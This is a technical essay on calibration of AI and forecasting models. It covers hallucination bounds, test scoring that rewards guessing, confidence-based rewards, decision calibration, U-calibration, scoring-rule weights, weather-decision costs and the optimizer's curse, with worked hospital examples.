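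Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, this share estimates how often the next birthday statement will be one that the training text did not contain. About 20% of birthday statements in new text will therefore be unfamiliar. A model that imitates this text well must also write unfamiliar birthdays about 20% of the time. Since it can't tell which date is right, about 364 out of every 365 of them will be wrong. In general,

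hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms

Miscalibration here is the gap between how often the model writes a piece of information and how often that information appears in real text. It does not measure whether answers given at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A model that replied "I don't know" to every question about an obscure birthday would make no false claims, but it would be miscalibrated in this sense because real text rarely contains that reply.

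The paper's title therefore suggests more than the paper proves. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that answers from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", would never hallucinate. The bound also gives no reason for models to invent titles of published articles, since most published titles appear many times in the training text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without one of the original assumptions, the error term grows with the size of the training text, so the bound becomes uninformative when there is enough text.

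Kalai and colleagues extended the argument in 2025 to errors of any kind, by comparing writing with the task of telling valid statements from errors. Take a test made up half of statements from real text and half of random errors. Accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ

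Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the difference between how often accepted statements appear in the model's text and in real text.

Each error that the test accepts has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, so the model generates accepted errors at least as often as the test accepts random ones. If the test rejects some share of real text, the model must generate rejected statements equally often, to within δ. At most |V|/|E| of the model's output can be both rejected and valid, because there are only |V| valid statements and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Adding the model's rates of accepted and rejected errors gives the bound, which has a factor of 2 because random errors and real text each make up half of the test.

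A model that cannot tell right birthdays from wrong ones gets about half of the test wrong, so nearly all the birthdays it writes are wrong. Pretraining keeps δ small. If δ were large, multiplying the probabilities of all accepted statements by one number would lower the loss, and Błasiok and colleagues expect a well-trained network to have already made such simple corrections.

### Tests that reward guessing

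Later training could teach a model to reply "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation of why hallucinations survive it. They start from the premises that developers tune their models to do well on the most popular tests, and that these tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten tests they examined worked this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for expressing uncertainty.

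If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average. Guessing therefore beats declining whenever p is above zero, even for a guessed birthday with odds of 1 in 365. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that declines when unsure, so developers who select for the score will select for guessing. Giving the model a search engine does not change this incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

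Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p exceeds t. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 50% and 9 points at 90%. (For 75% the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) The calculation is the same as for the treatment threshold, with a wrong answer in place of a needless treatment. A tester can ask the same questions with several targets to check whether the model answers only when it is confident enough, without interpreting its wording or asking for a number.

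The arithmetic is correct, and the count of tests supports the second premise. The evidence that these tests cause hallucinations in the models people use is weaker, because the paper has no experiment showing that changing the scoring reduces them. The HotpotQA results above fit the explanation, since a model trained only on right-or-wrong rewards seems to have claimed near-certainty about everything. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a single penalty treats all errors as equally serious, which is rarely true in medicine.

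### Adding a proper score to the reward

Damani and colleagues changed the reward itself. Their model writes out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence q. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

p² − (p − q)²

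For any given answer, the best confidence is q = p. The reward is then p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Both terms are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. The logarithmic loss could not replace the Brier score as the second term, because its penalties are too large. An honest answer at 50% confidence would get 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer at 0%.

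On HotpotQA, the new reward reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%. On the six other datasets, the ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.21 and the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.68, better than any source in the table. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only to 0.34, whereas the model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

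When the researchers sampled several answers and weighted each vote by the model's improved confidence estimates, accuracy was higher than with a plain majority vote. However, an ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and on those questions the model's confidence in answers that contradict each other often added up to more than 100%.

Later papers found that this reward can reduce accuracy on harder problems. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning on maths. Both gave about 90% accuracy on a standard set of problems. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition, accuracy was 32.8% with the new reward and 42.5% without it, though the new reward gave a lower ECE (0.22 against 0.37). *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reports a run in which accuracy peaked after about 400 steps and then fell while the Brier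 score kept improving. On one dataset, a small model only ever stated its confidence as 0%, 10% or 20%.

These results do not contradict the proof, which describes the best possible outcome, not how training gets there. The formula may also explain them. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one, so the difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%. With the ordinary reward, the difference is always 1. Training may therefore do less to improve answers to problems that the model usually gets wrong.

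Other researchers have changed the reward or the confidence it scores. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) identifies which rewards encourage both accuracy and calibration, and notes that two other recent proposals are not proper scoring rules, so they may not produce calibrated confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

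### What trained confidence measures

Good calibration on the training task does not reveal what a model has learned to detect. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, investigated this with ten fairly small open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered directly, without written reasoning, so the researchers could read two quantities from the token probabilities. Accuracy was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Consistency measured how far the model concentrated its probability on any one option, right or wrong:

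consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here H is the entropy of the model's probabilities and M is the number of options. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy is 1%, but its consistency is 0.88.

The researchers then trained each model, together with a probe on its final layer, to predict its accuracy before it answered, and tested it on topics that were not in this training. Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.04. Afterwards, the probe's prediction correlated with accuracy at 0.73. Part of this gain may come from using a probe instead of stated confidence.

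On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the prediction followed accuracy almost perfectly. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions, where the test topics were quite different from the training topics, the prediction followed consistency (0.94) more closely than accuracy (0.81). The model greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing, although its true accuracy was often lower.

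Models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency more closely when tested on science or medicine. Across more than 38,000 test questions, predictions matched consistency more closely the further a question was from the training questions. The models learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy only later.

Yax and colleagues point out that a model has access to its own beliefs but not to the truth. It may have learned a common misconception as firmly as a fact, and both can produce the same internal activity. To predict such errors, it has to learn from examples which topics it gets wrong, and that knowledge applies only to similar questions.

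Outside its training topics, a trained probe tends to miss errors that the model makes consistently, much as agreement among samples does. If a hospital buys a model whose developer trained its confidence on general questions, that confidence may still be informative, since a correlation of 0.81 is high, but only labelled cases from the hospital's own field would reveal the consistent errors. The study did not include large models or ones that reason before answering, which might catch some of these errors by checking their work. For agents that take many steps, Lin and colleagues found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a simple baseline.

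### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting tournaments test probabilities on events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in the training text. The forecasting site Metaculus scores each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome, which rewards both calibration and discrimination.

In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which are programs built on language models. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.94). Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Professionals still took the top four individual places. Adding more bots to the team did not help, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

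In other comparisons, AI systems have matched or beaten human forecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that they took first, second and fifth place in the summer's Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and programs. AI systems have probably also matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on ForecastBench, a continuously updated set of questions. The organisers' report, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, notes that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment.

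These scores come from systems built for forecasting, which gather recent news and in some cases combine several language models. A user who asks a chatbot for a probability may get a worse estimate. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* put general models like ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems.

It also describes a weakness in conditional forecasts, which estimate how probable one event is if another happens. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters. A hospital choosing a treatment needs conditional forecasts because it has to compare the patient's chance of recovery with the treatment and without it.

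## When calibrated probabilities lead to good decisions

The usual argument for acting on a model's probabilities is that an agent decides well if the probabilities are calibrated, it knows how bad each error is, and it takes the action with the highest expected utility. If "calibrated" refers to the whole list of probabilities, these premises support a precise but weaker conclusion, and calibration in this sense is very hard to achieve when there are many possible answers.

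### What full calibration guarantees

For yes-or-no decisions, the cost threshold selects the action that is better on average across patients who receive the same output from a calibrated network. Full calibration extends this to any number of answers and actions, because among patients who receive the same list of probabilities, each answer occurs at exactly the listed rate. No policy can distinguish between these patients using only the list, so no policy based only on the network's output does better on average than trusting its probabilities.

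An agent's swap regret is the average utility it could have gained by consistently replacing one action with another, such as withholding treatment every time it chose to treat. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, credit Foster and Vohra with the observation that forecasts are perfectly calibrated if and only if every agent that trusts them has zero swap regret, whatever its utilities.

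The restriction to policies that use only the output is important because a network that always gives the base rate is fully calibrated, as Simeone also notes, so trusting it is "optimal" in this sense too. Even an informative network can leave out something the hospital knows. Suppose it gives 100 patients a 15% risk and 15 of them are ill. With the earlier losses of 9 and 1, the hospital treats them all and loses 0.85 per patient. If 50 of the patients have a fever and a 28% risk, and the other 50 have a 2% risk, treating only those with a fever would cut the loss to 0.45 per patient. Multicalibration, a stronger condition, requires calibration within every group that an algorithm of limited complexity can identify, so it would rule out this error if patients with a fever are one of those groups.

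Full calibration also takes an impractical amount of labelled data when there are many possible answers. Suppose a network gives only probabilities that are multiples of 10%. It can give 11 different lists of probabilities for two possible answers, 66 for three, and 8,008 for seven. Checking each list on 100 patients would take 1,100 labelled cases for two answers and about 800,000 for seven. A similar difficulty arises when forecasters make predictions one after another. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) cites two proofs from 2025 that, with enough possible outcomes, the number of predictions needed grows exponentially as the permitted calibration error shrinks.

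### Decision calibration

Most agents choose among a few actions, so most differences between lists of probabilities make no difference to what they do. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, use this to define a weaker condition. Take a set of loss functions that users might have. A network is decision calibrated for that set if

E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p̂))]

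for every loss ℓ in the set and every rule δ that would be optimal for some loss in the set. Here p̂ is the predicted list, δ turns the list into an action, Y is the real outcome and Ŷ is an imaginary outcome drawn from p̂. The left side is the loss a hospital would calculate from the predictions alone, and the right side is the loss it really incurs.

The definition gives the hospital two guarantees. It can estimate its average loss before it learns any diagnosis, and it can't reduce that loss by acting as if it had one of the other loss functions in the set, for example by moving its threshold from 10% to 20%. The second guarantee holds because the hospital's rule minimises the calculated loss, which equals the real loss for every rule based on a loss function in the set.

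Older definitions of calibration are special cases of decision calibration, each for a different set of users. Calibration of the top answer is decision calibration for people who either name an answer or reply "I don't know", and for whom all wrong answers are equally bad. That covers a system that passes doubtful scans to a doctor, but not one that must decide whether a 15% chance of melanoma justifies treatment. Class-wise calibration covers decisions about one class at a time. Full calibration covers every possible loss function, including those with an enormous number of actions, which is why it takes so much data.

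Each rule with at most K actions divides the possible lists into at most K regions, one per action. The network is decision calibrated if, for every such division, the average prediction in each region equals the average outcome there. Zhao and colleagues prove that the number of labelled cases needed for an approximate check grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and answers. Their correction procedure finds the division with the largest errors, adds the average error in each region to the predictions there, and repeats until the remaining errors are small. The procedure does not increase the squared error of the predictions, apart from a small allowance for sampling.

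One test of the correction procedure used a network that sorts skin images into seven categories with about 90% accuracy. With a loss function based on medical knowledge and a choice between treating and not treating, a hospital's real loss was generally much higher than the loss it would have calculated. After the correction, the two almost matched. Across 500 random loss functions with three actions, the procedure reduced both the average and the worst gap between real and calculated loss more than an established recalibration method did. The real loss fell only slightly, so the hospital mainly gained a better estimate of how much it would lose.

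On ImageNet, with 1,000 categories and 40,000 images for the correction, the benefits were smaller and the risk of overfitting was greater. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* shows that decision calibration is also computationally inefficient, even with two actions. Zhao and colleagues replace the exact search with a smoother one that runs quickly but might miss the worst division.

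### Acting on a partly calibrated forecast

The four researchers who developed Risk-Averse Calibration have also studied what an agent should do when its forecasts have only some of these guarantees. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, describe a guarantee by a set of tests. Each test h is a function of the forecast f(X), and the forecast passes if

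E[h(f(X)) · (Y − f(X))] = 0

If h is 1 for forecasts above 10% and 0 for the rest, the forecasts pass the test when the errors of those above 10% average to zero. Passing every possible test is equivalent to full calibration.

A cautious agent considers every pattern of true frequencies consistent with the tests its forecasts pass, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those patterns. If the forecasts pass no tests, the agent ignores them and prepares for the worst outcome, and if they pass all tests, it treats them as the true frequencies.

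Kiyani and colleagues prove that once the forecasts pass a few tests, one for each action, trusting them is the best worst-case policy. The test for an action is 1 for the forecasts that would lead a trusting agent to take that action and 0 otherwise. Passing these tests is a version of decision calibration. Passing further tests doesn't change the best policy, so the agent can stop being cautious as soon as the forecasts pass these few.

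A trusting agent's average utility depends only on the average outcome in each action's region. The tests fix those averages, so the agent's utility is the same under every pattern it has to consider. In one of those patterns the forecasts are exactly right, and no policy does better than trusting them. Any other policy's worst case is at least as bad as its result under that pattern, so no policy has a better worst case than trusting the forecasts.

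This guarantee concerns the worst case, and a better policy may exist in reality. Suppose the hospital treats two equally large groups, with forecasts of 12% and 40% and true risks of 5% and 47%. The forecasts and the true risks both average 26%, so the errors cancel and the forecasts pass the test. Treating everyone gives an average loss of 0.74 per patient, while treating only the second group would give 0.49. The guarantee still holds because the hospital cannot tell from its tests that the second policy is better. The first group's true risk could just as well have been above 12%, in which case withholding treatment would have increased the loss.

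When forecasts have been corrected only in bins, as in some forms of recalibration, the cautious agent should act on the bin's average. If the forecasts between 5% and 15% average 9%, it withholds treatment from everyone in that bin, including a patient at 14%, because the correction doesn't guarantee that this patient's risk is above 9%.

Ordinary training is enough to make a network pass some tests. If a network predicts numbers with a linear last layer and is trained to a minimum of squared error, its errors are uncorrelated with its forecasts. Kiyani and colleagues derived the cautious policy for this case and tried it on choosing the capacity of a bicycle-hire scheme and the size of investments in Californian housing. On ordinary test data, its average utility was 2% lower in the first task and 4% lower in the second than that of a policy that trusted the forecasts. When the researchers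 changed the outcomes to hurt the trusting policy as much as the test allowed, the cautious policy did better by 5% and 7%. Whether the cautious policy is worth using depends on how likely such changes are, which the experiments could not show.

### Forecasting for an unknown user

A weather service or a company that sells predictions often doesn't know its users' costs. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that choosing the forecaster with the best Brier score can harm some users. In its example, half of all events happen, and a forecaster who only says 0% or 100% is right 80% of the time. This forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

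Their unlucky user has the same cost threshold as the hospital, 10%. Suppose half the patients are ill. If the hospital trusts the confident forecaster, it leaves 10% of all patients ill and untreated, at a loss of 9 each, and needlessly treats another 10%, at a loss of 1 each. Its average loss is 1.00 per patient. With a constant forecast of 50%, it would treat everyone and lose only 0.50 per patient. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no bounded proper scoring rule avoids this problem when used alone.

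Their alternative considers all users at once. If a user trusts the forecasts, the loss from acting on them is itself a proper scoring rule, so each user corresponds to a rule ℓ. With forecasts pₜ, outcomes xₜ and an overall frequency β, the U-calibration error is

max over ℓ of Σₜ [ℓ(pₜ, xₜ) − ℓ(β, xₜ)]

where every ℓ lies between −1 and 1. This is the most that any user loses in total by trusting the forecasts instead of acting on the base rate. If it is small compared with the number of forecasts, every user does about as well as with the base rate, or better. It is never more than four times the total calibration error, so calibrated forecasts are safe for everyone.

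For yes-or-no events, a service can check forecasts for every user by checking one threshold at a time. Any bounded scoring rule is a weighted sum of V-shaped rules, each corresponding to a single threshold, plus terms that don't affect the comparison. The worst V-shaped rule gives at least half of the U-calibration error. This method doesn't work with more than two outcomes, where forecasts can be well calibrated for each outcome separately and still have a large U-calibration error.

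U-calibration is also easier to achieve than calibration. Kleinberg and colleagues give a method whose average U-calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T forecasts, even for the worst sequence of outcomes. No method can guarantee that rate for ordinary calibration error.

But doing as well as the base rate is a low standard. Hu and Wu describe a forecaster who says 25% for half of all events, none of which happen, and 75% for the other half, all of which do. This forecaster's U-calibration error is zero. The hospital with a 10% threshold would treat everyone and lose 0.50 per patient, the same as it would with the base rate. If the forecaster had said 0% and 100%, the hospital would have lost nothing.

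### Calibration error as lost utility

For each decision task, Hu and Wu calculate the average utility an agent would gain if each forecast were replaced by the observed frequency of the event when that forecast was given. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) describes this gain as a form of swap regret. The calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest such gain over all tasks with utilities between 0 and 1. It is zero only if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

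In the paper's main example, half the forecasts give a 40% chance of rain, and it rains after 20% of them. The other half give a 60% chance, and it rains after 80% of them. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20. A person who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50% loses nothing from this miscalibration, because each forecast is on the same side of the threshold as the true frequency. Someone with a 30% threshold would be worse off, because they would take an umbrella on days when the true chance of rain is only 20%.

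For yes-or-no events, the two measures are related by

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 · ECE

An ECE of 0.03 therefore means that no user loses more than 6% of the range of their utilities by trusting the forecasts. Knowing the task gives a tighter limit. For the hospital, the difference in expected loss between treating and withholding changes by 0.10 for each percentage point of risk, so the extra loss per patient can't exceed ten times the ECE, or 0.30 here. That is still large compared with the 0.465 the hospital loses per patient with a calibrated network in the earlier example with 1,000 scans.

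Like the ECE, the CDL is hard to measure from a sample. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. Every forecast in a sample is different, so in hindsight each could be "recalibrated" to 0% or 100% to match its outcome. The sample's CDL is therefore at least 1/9, however large the sample, although the true value is zero. The paper also proves that no measure can both bound the loss of every user who acts on the exact forecasts and approach zero as the sample from a calibrated forecaster grows.

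The paper's solution is for users to round each probability before acting on it. Many forecasts then share the same rounded value, so a sample shows how often the event follows each value. Twice the ECE of the rounded forecasts is an upper bound on the user's swap regret. As with the bins of the ordinary ECE, the best number of rounding levels grows with the cube root of the number of cases. The paper's new measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, needs fewer cases for the same precision, at a rate close to the best possible. Rounding loses some information, but the user controls the rounding and doesn't have to assume anything about the forecaster's errors.

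### The costs that each score assumes

A developer choosing between networks usually wants a single score that ranks them. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, ask what each common score assumes about the decisions that people will make. They scale the two costs so that they sum to one. A needless treatment then costs c, which is also the cost threshold, and a missed disease costs 1 − c. For a predicted risk f, the loss at threshold c is

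1 − c if the patient is ill and f ≤ c
c if the patient is healthy and f > c

and zero otherwise. If we multiply this loss by 2 and add it up over all thresholds from 0 to 1, an ill patient contributes the integral of 2(1 − c) from f to 1, which is (1 − f)². A healthy patient contributes the integral of 2c from 0 to f, which is f². These are the Brier scores for the two outcomes, so the Brier score is an average loss over users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

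Buja and colleagues showed in 2005 that other scores come from other weights π(c). The last two columns give the total weight on two ranges of thresholds.

| Score | Weight on threshold c | Thresholds from 0.1% to 1% | Thresholds from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic loss | 1 / (c(1 − c)) | 2.31 | 2.20 |
| Brier score | 2 | 0.018 | 0.80 |
| Error rate | All at c = 50% | 0 | 2 |

The logarithmic loss gives thresholds between 0.1% and 1% slightly more weight than those between 10% and 50%, and its weight grows without limit as the threshold approaches 0 or 1. Schneider and colleagues call all three sets of weights "pathological". The error rate weights both errors equally, as if they were always equally harmful, and the logarithmic loss emphasises decisions where one error does almost no harm and a fixed policy would do. The criticism seems too strong for the Brier score, since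 spreading the weight evenly across thresholds is a natural choice for someone who knows nothing about the users. But the Brier score suits medicine badly, because most of its weight falls on thresholds far above 10%.

The ECE does not correspond to any set of weights. Suppose a bin contains four patients, three of them ill, so that the observed frequency is 75%. If the three ill patients all have a predicted risk of 74%, raising the healthy patient's predicted risk from 72% to 78% reduces the calibration error from 1.5 points to zero. If the ill patients are at 76%, the same change raises the error from zero to 1.5 points. But raising a healthy patient's predicted risk cannot improve the decision for that patient at any threshold. Unlike the loss from treating a patient, the effect of a prediction on the ECE depends on the other predictions in its bin.

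This is consistent with Hu and Wu's limits. A small ECE guarantees that decisions based on the forecasts are nearly as good as decisions based on recalibrated ones, but it doesn't reliably indicate which of two networks leads to better decisions.

Schneider and colleagues also consider decisions that involve picking the k highest-ranked cases, such as the 20 patients most in need of a scan. None of the usual scores matches these decisions, because the scores count errors on all cases, while only the cases at the top affect the result.

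Their remedy is to choose the weights openly. A prior-weighted utility metric takes a family of decisions, with a parameter θ such as the threshold, and averages the loss using weights that describe plausible users:

M = ∫ −U_θ(f, y) π(θ) dθ

Here U_θ is the utility of acting on the predictions f when the outcomes are y. The result is still a proper scoring rule. For a hospital whose doctors have thresholds spread evenly between 5% and 20%, the average loss is 0.100 for the confident forecaster from the U-calibration example and 0.0625 for the constant forecast of 50%. The Brier score instead ranks the confident forecaster as better.

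In experiments with ten classifiers and ten models that predict numbers, the rankings by the new metrics were closer to the rankings by the matching utilities than those by any standard score. This was largely to be expected, because the researchers had built the metrics from the same families of utilities. Their case studies are a better test because the payoffs came from real markets. In the first, a wind farm sells electricity a day ahead and pays a penalty if it produces more or less than it promised, so it should bid only when its forecast is certain enough. The researchers used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, to compare each score's ranking of the models with the ranking by payoff.

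The median τ was −0.16 for the logarithmic loss, −0.24 for the ECE and 0.09 for the mean squared error. Both new metrics had the highest median, 0.16, but that is still weak agreement, and their values ranged from below zero to about 0.4 across repeated test samples. The study is stronger evidence against the usual scores than for the new ones. The paper reports that the new metrics matched the payoffs reliably in two other case studies, on approving credit and on lending between individuals, even where their weights differed strongly from the real costs.

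### Weather forecasts with similar scores and different costs

*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2026) compares two weather models by the decisions they would lead to. The European weather centre's IFS ENS simulates the physics of the atmosphere, while ArchesWeatherGen is a neural network trained on past weather. Each model produced sets of 50 alternative forecasts for Europe in 2021, up to 15 days ahead. A simulated user then chose the action with the lowest average cost across the 50 forecasts in a set.

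In the frost task, a farmer decides whether to protect plants that die below a certain temperature, which the researchers varied from −4°C to 4°C. The farmer loses up to 10r by missing a frost and up to 10(1 − r) by protecting the plants needlessly. With r = 0.9, these maximum losses are 9 and 1, the same as the hospital's. The heat task has the same form, with thresholds from 30°C to 38°C. In the wind task, a power company chooses among 11 amounts of electricity to promise, from nothing to full capacity, and pays a penalty for any shortfall.

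The usual measure for such forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier score over all possible temperatures. By this measure, the two models predicted temperatures 15 days ahead about equally well. But the neural network led to costs up to 15% lower than the physical model for farmers with hardy plants, and up to 11% higher for those with sensitive plants. For heat warnings ten days ahead, it reduced costs by up to 9% at the highest thresholds. In the wind task, where the costs depend on the whole range of wind speeds, the models differed little.

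We would expect this pattern if a general score averages over many thresholds. One model can be better at −4°C and the other at 4°C, and the differences cancel in the average. Because the overall scores were so close, the study doesn't show that a model with a clearly better overall score leads to worse decisions.

Raeth and Ludwig also report the gap between expected and observed costs. For frost, this gap was up to 19% smaller with the neural network at low thresholds and up to 15% larger at high ones. They present it as a measure of decision calibration, but they average the size of the gap on each forecast, so the result can't be zero even for perfect probabilities. For example, a hospital that treats patients with a true risk of 15% expects a loss of 0.85 each time but observes either 1 or 0, so the gap averages 0.255. The observed costs are therefore more reliable.

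The researchers found no published cost functions for weather decisions, so they had to design plausible ones, and the largest differences come from the extremes of the range they tried. They also judged the models against different records of the weather, IFS ENS against the European centre's operational analysis and the neural network against a historical reconstruction called ERA5. Some of the difference in costs could therefore come from the records instead of the forecasts.

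## Why calibrated predictions do not add up to a calibrated agent

The guarantees for calibrated forecasts cover an agent that acts once on a single list of probabilities. Many agents have a separate estimate for each action, choose the action with the best estimate, and repeat this many times. Such an agent can be wrong about how well it will do even when all its estimates are calibrated, because choosing the best estimate tends to select actions that are overestimated, and because the chance that a whole run succeeds depends on how the results of its steps are related.

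### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose an agent has ten treatment plans for a patient and an estimate of how much good each would do. The plans' true values follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is the true value plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41. The largest of ten draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.54, so the highest estimate averages 1.41 × 1.54 = 2.18. Half the variance of the estimates comes from real differences between the plans and half from error, so the true value of the plan with the highest estimate averages only half of 2.18, or 1.09.

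Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Each of the ten estimates is unbiased, so the error would average zero if the agent picked a plan at random. But a plan is more likely to look best when its error is positive, so the chosen plan's error is usually positive.

An agent can choose well and still overestimate what its choice will bring, which is the problem that *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, explains. Here the chosen plan is worth 1.09 on average, compared with zero for a random one. The best of the ten plans is worth 1.54 on average, but the agent doesn't always find it. *Valuing Winners* (2026) therefore separates two errors. The estimate for the chosen option exceeds that option's true value (by 1.09 in this example) and also the true value of the best option (by 0.64).

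Adding options makes the disappointment worse. When every option is worth zero and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the option with the highest estimate appears to be worth 0.85 on average if there are three options, and about 2 if there are 30, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The bias shrinks slowly as the options' true values get further apart. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) consider three options whose true values are spaced one standard deviation of error apart. The agent picks the best one 73% of the time, but its average disappointment is still 0.54, rather than the 0.22 reported in the original paper.

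### Correcting the estimates with a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which describes how the true values vary between options. Write m for the average true value, s for the standard deviation of the true values and e for that of the errors. With bell curves, Bayes' rule gives

corrected value = m + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (estimate − m)

In the example, the correction halves every estimate, so the winner's falls from 2.18 to 1.09, which is right on average. It remains right after selection because the corrected estimate is already the average true value of an option with that original estimate. The other nine estimates contain no further information about this option, so knowing that they were lower doesn't change that average.

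If all the errors have the same standard deviation, the correction leaves the options in the same order. Otherwise it can change the choice. With the same prior, an estimate of 2.0 with an error standard deviation of 1 shrinks to 1.0, while an estimate of 1.5 with an error standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.2, so the second option becomes the better choice.

A wrong prior either leaves some of the bias or overcorrects for it. If the agent assumes that the true values have a standard deviation of 2, it multiplies its estimates by 0.8 and values the winner at 1.74. If it assumes 0.5, it multiplies them by 0.2 and values the winner at 0.44. The right prior depends on how much the true values vary, but the agent does not know those values, which is why it needs the correction.

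*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) shows what it takes to get a prior. The paper studies language models that improve their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, scored them on a small set of questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. To get the prior, Hu and Tang ran a separate pilot in which they also scored every version on 600 other questions. One prior was not enough for a whole run, because the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often improved it, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites did.

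The bias grows when most changes are harmful. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by one standard deviation of the measurement error. It will still score higher than the current version 16% of the time, and when it does, it will appear to raise accuracy by about half a standard deviation on average.

With 16 questions and the prior from the pilot, Hu and Tang's model predicted that rewrites accepted in the first round would look 9.0 percentage points better than they were. The observed difference was 9.1 points, but the prediction was accurate only on average. For one set of questions the model predicted 7.0 points and the result was 12.9, and for another it predicted 5.9 and the result was 1.9.

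The formula also assumes new questions in every round, but most such systems reuse the same ones. After complete runs, the final score exceeded accuracy on other questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. None of the stricter acceptance rules beat keeping the highest scorer. Scoring the first and latest versions on 64 questions not used for selection removed the average bias in the estimated gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

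### Calibrated models that promise false gains

The corrected estimates are calibrated, because options with a corrected value of 1.09 are worth 1.09 on average. But calibration prevents the optimiser's curse only if each estimate remains calibrated once the agent takes the other estimates into account.

Suppose a network forecasts each patient's chance of recovery with drug A and with drug B. The drugs work equally well, and any difference between the two forecasts is error. The four combinations below are equally common.

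| Forecast for drug A | Forecast for drug B | True chance of recovery with either drug |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 70% |
| 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 40% | 60% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 30% |

Of the patients with a 60% forecast for drug A, half have a true recovery chance of 70% and half have 50%, so the forecast is right on average. The 40% forecasts and those for drug B are also right on average, so the forecasts for each drug are calibrated. An agent that gives each patient the drug with the higher forecast will predict 60% recovery in the first three groups and 40% in the last, or 55% overall. Only 50% will recover, as they would under any other policy, so the agent overestimates recovery by five percentage points.

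Full calibration would prevent this error, but it would have to hold for every pair of forecasts here, and it holds for none in the table. A test of decision calibration would expose the error.

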